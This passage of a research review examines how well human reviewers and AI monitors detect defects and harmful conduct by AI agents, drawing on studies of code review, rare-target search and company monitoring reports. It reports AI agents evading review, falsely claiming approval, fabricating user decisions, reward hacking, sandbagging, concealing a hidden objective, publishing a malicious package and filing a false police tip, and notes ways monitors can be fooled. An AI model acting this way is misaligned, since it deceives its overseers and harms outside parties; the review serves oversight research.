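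Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but their checks were better. They produced evidence of the defect in 20 of 35 tasks, up from 15 of 36, and recognised it in 19 of those 20, up from 11 of 15. One participant said that the first round's results had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". All participants saw their first-round results, so the study cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. The difference matters for monitors, who may get practice without ever learning which harmful sessions they approved.

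### Having the material but not looking for the defect

The study never varied the amount of context, so it cannot show whether more context makes people better or worse at finding defects. Participants had what they needed to find the defect: a short function, a list of requirements and a way to run any test they liked. Many still did not look for the information that would reveal it, which suggests a problem other than overload or dilution.

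At most, dilution could explain the five cases of misread evidence, and nothing in the study shows that other material caused them.

The passing check probably also reassured people, much as a persuasive summary might. The evidence for this is mainly what participants said, because every silent defect came with a pass and no group worked without checks. Participants easily identified the blatant defects, but the comment had pointed those out, so the difference in detection can't be attributed to the pass alone.

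Other developers also rely on passing tests. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. Several treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One argued that with good enough tests, developers could treat the code as "a complete black box".

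Most of these developers did not make a point of reading the agent's reasoning while it worked, and the few who looked at logs or traces only skimmed them. They usually gave agents small tasks, which may have made closer monitoring seem unnecessary. The material they left unread could neither weaken their judgment nor alert them to a problem.

Long output may also lead people to rely on simple signals such as a passing check. In *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), software engineers paid less attention as an agent's task went on, and some felt overwhelmed by the amount of text it produced. They preferred the easiest checks that would confirm the task was finished, and looked deeper only when those failed. A long record could therefore discourage people from reading, and a passing check could give them a reason to stop.

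Giving people less to read would not necessarily help them catch bugs. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports a survey of 116 people, of whom 99.1% had at least once accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who read code more carefully reported fewer such cases (correlation −0.53). These results are self-reported, and careful readers may also differ in other ways, such as testing more.

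In the invented session with the fraudulent supplier, the accounting software's acceptance of the new bank details is like a passing check. A monitor might take it as a sign that the agent had followed the procedure, but the software would have accepted a tick whether or not it was true.

### Confidence, thoroughness and time

After each task, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix a silent defect (79%), they gave a 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, their confidence averaged 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they didn't. In the second, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. A company that gave code a second review only when the programmer's confidence was 3 or lower would have skipped about four fifths of these failures.

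Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. The sixteen people who fixed only one of the two silent defects rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. But people used the scale differently, so a supervisor would learn more by comparing a monitor's ratings with that monitor's usual ones than with a colleague's.

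Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code rather than checking it more carefully.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that avoided this problem because its 86 programmers only had to judge assertions, not repair code. An assertion is a line of code that tests whether a result meets some condition, for example that a list is sorted. Participants saw a function with an AI-written assertion about its result and said whether the assertion was correct. On average, they spent 123 seconds on the wrong assertions they recognised and 97 seconds on the wrong ones they accepted.

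Even this doesn't show that slowing down helps people find errors. In a smaller follow-up, participants often worked through a counterexample only after they suspected a mistake, so the suspicion may have caused the extra time.

Participants' confidence was no better a guide to their accuracy here, averaging about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 whether they were right or wrong. They accepted 74% of correct assertions but rejected only 49% of incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6 and a criterion of about 0.3. This means they were somewhat able to tell correct assertions from incorrect ones but tended to accept both.

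This experiment varied context, unlike the silent-defect study. Some assertions came with a plain-English comment, which could be accurate, wrong, too strict or incomplete. Comments made no significant difference to accuracy overall, but people took longer when they had one.

Incomplete comments, which left out one of the assertion's conditions, caused the most trouble. People were right 54.3% of the time with an incomplete comment and 62.7% with none, a difference the researchers call anecdotal. The difference between incomplete and accurate comments was significant (p = 0.037). People were also more confident with an incomplete comment than with none (4.25 versus 3.99, p = 0.005). Extra context can therefore make programmers more confident without making them more accurate, and they may miss an omission in a comment as easily as a missing step in a reasoning trace.

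People may be confident in a check for reasons other than its quality. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) surveyed researchers who write code with AI and found that their confidence in their checking was not reliably related to how they had checked. It was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and how well they thought they could have managed without it.

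### After a visible failure

Seeing the agent fail seems to have made participants more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The researchers suggest that a visible failure renews scrutiny and that a single success may be enough to weaken it again.

This result is tentative because the two groups contained 12 and six people. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.046), though it remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Overall, participants fixed about 40% of silent defects, whether these came before or after the blatant defect in the same round. That comparison is also weak, because everyone had already seen a blatant defect by the second round.

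The study also gives no false-alarm rate, such as how often participants changed code that was already correct. Without one, readers can't calculate d′ or the criterion. A visible failure may have made people better at recognising defects, or just more suspicious of all the agent's code.

### Losing track of the agent's work

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue more broadly that people miss an agent's mistakes because overseers lose situation awareness, meaning they no longer perceive and understand what matters about the state of the system. This is part of the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have handed a task to a machine struggle to step in when it fails.

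The idea comes from research on automation, particularly in aviation. SA Technologies, a firm that specialises in situation awareness, gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have lost track of which mode the autopilot was in and set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make this problem worse. Agents produce plans, actions and reasoning faster than people can review them, and repeated approval requests wear down people's attention. People who no longer do the work themselves also lose the skills they need to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer." They accept that better explanations and logs are part of the solution, but argue that people need attention and judgment to use them, and that relying on agents weakens both.

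This is a position paper with no new data. Its best-established evidence comes from older automation. It cites a 1995 experiment in which an expert system took over a navigation task, and low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the system failed. The evidence on current AI is more mixed and includes the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, blog and Reddit posts by individual users, an observational study of doctors performing colonoscopies, and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. None of these tested whether people who lose track of an agent's work miss more of its mistakes.

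The silent-defect study didn't test this either, because nobody checked code they had written themselves. Some of its results fit the argument. One participant accepted code after understanding the expected output but not all of the implementation, and more skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects (17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones). If using AI agents had eroded people's skills, those with more experience of agents might have done worse than the others. They didn't, but with only 36 participants, the study could easily have missed such an effect.

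There is better evidence that people understand less of their code when an agent writes it. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code.

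Students who used the agent understood less even though it showed them each proposed edit and summarised what it had done. Those who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less than those who reviewed them. The experiment measured understanding but not whether students found defects, so it supports only the first half of the argument. To test the rest, researchers could plant the same defects in both groups' code and see which group found more.

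Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to keep overseers engaged, including regular practice without AI and planted errors that show whether someone is still paying attention. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The result from *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that finding a planted error might also make a monitor more alert. But if that effect fades after one case without an error, a company would have to plant errors very often to maintain it, and monitors would spend much of their time catching them.

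## Human review of transcripts for harmful conduct

The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* had a list of requirements for each function, so they could work out what a mistake would look like. A person reviewing transcripts for harmful conduct may have to recognise sabotage, deception or an agent switching off its own oversight, and most transcripts contain none of these.

There is little direct evidence on how well people detect harmful conduct in transcripts, and even less on whether context helps them. A good experiment would randomly assign reviewers a short or a full version of the same sessions, some of them harmful, and compare hits and false alarms. The studies of browser agents, code and reasoning traces didn't make this comparison. In *SHADE-Arena* (2025), a benchmark of sabotage by AI agents, human reviewers often failed to tell sabotage from honest work. The rest of the evidence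 is indirect and comes from company reports, research on rare targets, a few case studies and tests of AI monitors.

### How developers review transcripts

Human reviewers seldom start with the full set of transcripts. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes how AI companies check the agents they use for their own work, including safety research and model training. AI monitors read the transcripts and flag suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and decide how to respond. GovAI calls this offline monitoring because it happens after the agent has acted.

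Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster form of monitoring, a classifier that checks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic and OpenAI test offline monitoring with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they construct to contain the kind of harm a misaligned AI might do. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but GovAI points out that it does not report how many reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. But employees may catch only the obvious cases, which would make this result less reassuring. GovAI knows of no other company that has published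 anything about its offline monitoring.

The missing figures matter because a harmful session has to get through several stages before anyone acts on it:

share caught = m × f × s × r

Here m is the share of harmful sessions that the company monitors, f is the share of those that the AI monitor flags, s is the share of flagged sessions that pass the later filters, and r is the share of those that human reviewers recognise as harmful. If these values are 95%, 90%, 90% and 80%, the whole process catches only about 62% of harmful sessions. An outsider who knew only the AI monitor's 90% would greatly overestimate how many are caught.

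Anthropic clarified in the changelog of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that its red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a safeguard, covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review and the share of those that reviewers escalate. The second figure would be the reviewers' hit rate, r in the formula. GovAI also asks companies to report the time between an attack and its detection, and to use synthetic attacks that resemble real ones. Its list does not include how often reviewers escalate harmless transcripts, so a team that escalated everything would appear perfect.

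### When almost every session is harmless

False alarms matter especially when harm is rare. Researchers studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public dataset and some from their own work. They looked for monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens the monitoring or review of its work without the user's permission. For example, some agents merged changes into the main version of a program without authorisation, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved the changes. Of the public sessions, 1.9% contained a severe case, meaning one that was blatant or had serious consequences.

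An AI judge produced the 1.9% figure using a written rubric, and a second model challenged each severe verdict. The researchers checked samples and refined the rubric as they went. The true rate could therefore be somewhat different, but 1.9% is a realistic working estimate.

In 10,000 such sessions, 190 would be severe and 9,810 would not. Suppose a human reviewer reads them all, catches 80% of the severe ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The table shows this reviewer's results and how they would change if extra context either raised the criterion by 0.5 or lowered d′ by 0.5.

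| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviewer (d′ = 2.5, c = 0.4) | 152 | 38 | 491 | 24% |
| Criterion raised by 0.5 | 120 | 70 | 157 | 43% |
| Sensitivity lowered by 0.5 | 137 | 53 | 800 | 15% |

Even the original reviewer is wrong about three flags in four. With a higher criterion, the reviewer misses 70 severe sessions instead of 38. A manager might still think the new display was an improvement, because the reviewer's flags become more reliable and colleagues have fewer to follow up. The loss of sensitivity would show up mainly as 300 more false alarms, and if a manager responded by asking for fewer flags, the reviewer would miss even more severe sessions.

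The same study shows why reviewers still need some context. The researchers also looked for overselling, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. In one case, an agent was supposed to ask the user a series of questions and record the answers. The tool for asking was broken, and all sixteen replies came back empty. The agent recorded a dozen decisions anyway, as if the user had made them. Its summary looked like a normal record of a conversation, and only the log showed that the replies were blank.

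### Why people miss rare targets

The reviewer in the table is equally careful with every session, but real people tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects on cluttered screens. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the screens contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

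People who almost never find anything get used to answering "no". They stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they answer "yes". In later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, false alarms fell as misses rose, so the effect is mostly a higher criterion rather than a loss of sensitivity.

Some of these misses may happen because people press the wrong key in haste. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their answers, most of the extra misses disappeared. But wrong keypresses can't explain the results of Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), who mixed X-rays of known breast cancers into the ordinary work of a screening clinic. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, compared with 12% in a laboratory session where half of the cases had cancer. The effect therefore seems to persist despite training and high stakes.

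None of these experiments used transcripts, which take much longer to review than a screen of objects and show harm through their meaning rather than their appearance. But a reviewer who has passed fifty harmless sessions in a row has the same reasons as the participants to stop early and doubt a weak sign. A longer transcript would give the reviewer more chances to stop before reaching the line that reveals the harm. If reviewers do behave this way, extra context would reduce detection more when harm is rare than in experiments where half of the cases are harmful. The experiments on rare targets did not test this.

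Screening sessions with an AI monitor first makes harm more common among the sessions that people read. Suppose the monitor catches 85% of the severe sessions and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would pass on about 652 of the 10,000 sessions, of which 162 would be severe, or about one in four, compared with one in 53 before screening. If the human reviewer still caught 80% and wrongly flagged 5%, the final list would have 129 severe sessions and 25 harmless ones.

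This calculation is too favourable, because a harmless session that the AI monitor flagged will probably look suspicious to a person too. The two-stage system also misses 61 severe sessions, 28 of which never reach a person, while the person who read everything missed 38. Still, Kale, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*, found that sending people only pre-flagged cases raised the share of misbehaviour caught by about 15% at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

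Companies could also put some of their synthetic attacks into the reviewers' queue, like the planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues propose. This would measure the reviewers' hit rate, as GovAI recommends, and give them attacks to find.

### Teams that found a hidden objective

The best evidence in favour of more context comes from an experiment whose participants knew there might be something to find. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the reward models used in training, even where this made its answers worse for users. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was.

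Three teams had access to the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the training data, tested the model's behaviour and used interpretability tools, which help researchers see what a model represents internally. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

This study tested only one model, and only one team had restricted access, so that team may have been unlucky or less skilled. The extra material was also unusually revealing, because the training data included documents about the reward-model flaws that the model had learned to exploit, and a team could find them with the right search. A reviewer with a sixty-page transcript may have no such documents. Even so, the other three teams had far more material than any reviewer in the dilution experiments and still found the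 problem.

This is probably because they were looking for the answer to a specific question. When someone reads a record from beginning to end, each neutral entry can weaken their overall impression, but someone trying to find out why a model behaves oddly can skip most of the record, and the skipped entries can't dilute their judgment. Doubling a record's length doubles the time it takes to read in full, but it may add only seconds to a keyword search, and the added material could contain the answer.

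A question also helps monitors notice when something is missing, which readers of reasoning traces often failed to do. In the invented session with the fraudulent supplier, a monitor who asks "Who rang the supplier, and when?" will look for the call and find that there wasn't one.

But people who search with a question usually find only the kind of thing they asked about. Anthropic learned this in 2026 after its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It missed a fourth because the search left out some transcripts from tests that also had internet access.

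Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe. People could not have read even a small fraction of this material. The wider search worked because Anthropic had a precise question and a way to answer it with little effort, but it could still have missed an incident that left none of the expected signs.

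### A trace that reassured the investigators

People can find a harmful transcript and still misjudge it. In the most serious of the four incidents, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, and it repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated.

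In July, Anthropic reported that the incidents known at the time were closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe its targets were part of the exercise. By September, the company thought Claude had ignored considerable evidence that the internet was real, and it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

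This is a rare documented case of people misjudging harmful conduct after reading a model's reasoning. They detected the harm, but reading the reasoning seems to have led them to underestimate how worrying it was. Anthropic says it was trying to disclose the incidents quickly, so haste may have contributed.

The researchers corrected the mistake by rerunning the model from various points in the transcript with different evidence. Stronger hints that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Reading more of the model's reasoning would probably not have shown this, because the model kept repeating the same excuse.

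The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise the results as signs of a real system, so removing context improved judgment in this case. But the copies were AI models and, unlike the original, had no task to finish, so this does not show that people would also do better with isolated results.

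### Why nobody noticed a false police tip for two months

The late discovery of another incident from July could mean that monitors lacked context or that nobody looked. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude did things on real websites that it should not have done, including submitting a sensitive form, exploiting a software flaw and working around restrictions on data. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact.

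In the best-known case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to the Associated Press's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled out a form on a Philadelphia police site on 18 July, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

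Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude's false homicide tip to Philadelphia police in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The Associated Press reports that the police learned of it from Anthropic on Wednesday, 7 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

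Missing context probably doesn't explain the 72 days. In the tip, the model claimed to recall seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene. Anyone who knew that an AI model had written this would know it was false, without needing the model's reasoning or the rest of the log. The web page also gave no description of the killer, which would have confirmed that the model was making things up. Anthropic already had the record, so it is more likely that no person had read it. An AI monitor may have processed it without raising an alert, in which case it would still have gone unread by people.

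Some context might even have reassured a reviewer. Bot Mutiny reports that the instructions told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms. A reviewer who checked each action against this list could have concluded that the model had followed its instructions.

The tip also shows the limits of a narrow search. Anthropic had already published the results of its search of 481 million transcripts when it found the tip. That search covered many kinds of test, but Anthropic was looking for incidents as serious as the break-ins. Even if the search included this transcript, it could easily have missed a false witness statement.

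The delay for the police lasted 81 days, but Anthropic had found the tip after 72, so the last nine days had nothing to do with detection. GovAI's proposed measure, the time between an attack and its detection, would count only the first 72 days.

### Three months of reading an AI tutor's conversations

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they taught a statistics course in which 159 students used an AI learning assistant. As part of their job, the tutors read anonymised conversations, looked for undesirable behaviour by the assistant and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week.

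There were 2,493 interactions. Eight tutors reviewing five a week for twelve weeks would cover about 480, or less than a fifth, even if no interaction was reviewed twice. The researchers treat this as an advantage because tutors could skip most of the material and keep their workload manageable. But it is a serious weakness for detecting rare harm, unless something directs reviewers to the conversations where it occurs.

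The tutors called the work "tiring", "boring" and "tedious". They had to read whole conversations, and one eventually did not want "to read it anymore". In questionnaires, they nevertheless rated the workload as tolerable. The repetition bothered them more, as did not knowing whether their feedback changed anything. One described catching misbehaviour as "a dopamine hit", which suggests that finding problems helps keep reviewers interested. Reviewers looking for rare harm would seldom have that experience.

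After two months, the researchers added several features to the software. The tutors particularly liked a filter for properties such as conversation length, because it let them concentrate on more interesting conversations. A monitor with the same filter might avoid long, routine sessions, so an agent could try to escape notice by making its sessions long and routine. The researchers also consider grouping conversations and summarising the assistant's behaviour, but note that this depends on accurate summaries.

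The tutors also disagreed about what to look for. One tutor noticed having treated the same thing as a problem in one chat and as the opposite in another. Several asked for shared guidance. Faas and colleagues argue that better software can't solve this, because someone has to decide how the assistant should behave. Until someone does, nobody can say how many problems reviewers miss. Reviewers judging whether an agent's form submission was harmful or merely unexpected would face the same difficulty.

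The study did not measure accuracy or compare short and long transcripts, and the faults the tutors reported mostly concerned teaching, such as hints that gave too much away. It is useful because it shows what regular review is like. People in most experiments read for only an hour or so, but these tutors had to keep reviewing throughout the semester, and they brought the task up less and less in their weekly meetings.

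### AI monitors with longer records

AI monitors don't get bored, so companies can have them read everything. Testing whether longer records reduce accuracy is easier with AI monitors than with people, and researchers have collected far more judgments from AI monitors.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five language models as monitors that had to accept or reject an AI assistant's restaurant recommendations. For example, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. Each recommendation either met all the user's requirements or failed to meet one. The monitor always saw the customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied only the trace, an account of how the assistant had supposedly checked its answer. In the longest version, the assistant claimed to have double-checked the requirement that the bad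 recommendation failed to meet.

The table shows the combined results when the reviews did not identify the restaurant. Rejecting a bad recommendation counts as a hit.

| Trace shown to the AI monitor | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.4 | −0.9 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 2.3 | −1.1 |
| Detailed account | 100% | 60% | 2.7 | −1.6 |
| Detailed account with a claim to have double-checked | 100% | 60% | 2.7 | −1.6 |

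Longer traces made the monitors more likely to reject good recommendations, but did not make them miss errors. Explanations had the opposite effect on people in the experiments on AI advice, who mostly became more willing to accept answers. The effect of longer traces varied greatly between models. Two Claude models changed little, while the false alarm rate of one of Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 58% to 96%. The Qwen model was about as confident when it wrongly rejected good work as when it correctly accepted it, so its confidence did not help identify the false alarms.

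Much of the problem came from how the evidence was displayed. About 60% of the false alarms included the complaint that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews removed this complaint and reduced false alarms, but in the three more suspicious models false alarms still rose as the trace became more detailed. Some of those models apparently treated a restaurant as failing any requirement that no review confirmed.

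When harm is rare, a more suspicious AI monitor would mostly add false alarms. The detailed trace cut misses from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. In 10,000 sessions with 190 harmful ones, that would mean about three more catches and about 2,060 more false alarms. Human reviewers would have to check them all, so giving the AI monitor longer traces could leave reviewers with more sessions to read and a smaller share that are harmful.

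In other results, reasoning traces helped AI monitors. METR, which evaluates AI models, built the MALT dataset from 10,919 transcripts of AI agents. It includes reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best AI monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs.

Access to the model's reasoning was important for detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking. METR suspects this is because cheating shows up in the model's code, whereas deliberate failure can look just like honest failure in the output. Context therefore helps when it contains evidence that the output lacks. METR cautions that many of its examples are obvious because researchers had told the models to misbehave, and that some sandbagging would leave no sign in any transcript.

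Reasoning traces can also mislead AI monitors. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated, but they caught the other incidents. The restaurant experiment could not have revealed this weakness, because the evidence against a bad recommendation was always visible.

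Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, gave eight AI monitors 237 solutions to hard physics questions. Telling the monitors the correct final answer raised the share of wrong-answer solutions they caught by 30 percentage points. It did not detectably help them catch flawed solutions that reached the right answer.

The researchers then gave seven of the monitors a wrong answer presented as correct. When this answer matched a solution's wrong conclusion, the monitors flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. When the false answer contradicted a sound solution, they flagged the solution 58 points more often and usually claimed to find an error in the middle of the reasoning. Although they appeared to check the argument, the monitors were largely checking whether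 the solution's answer matched the one they had been given.

None of these results settles how well human monitors would perform. An AI monitor can process every line of a transcript in seconds, so the restaurant and MALT experiments don't test the fatigue, skimming and early stopping that make long records risky for people. The rise in false alarms may not occur in people either, since it varied so much between models and most of the human results went in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues tested no human monitors, and they accept that a trace might hide an error when the evidence against it is less visible.

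METR's result shows that a trace can contain useful evidence, but a person still has to find it and believe it. MALT can't show how often people do, because its labels come from human reviewers. Contractors and staff checked 2,690 of the transcripts, and METR scores the AI monitors against their labels. To measure people in the same way, researchers would need to know in advance which transcripts contained harmful conduct and keep that information from the reviewers.
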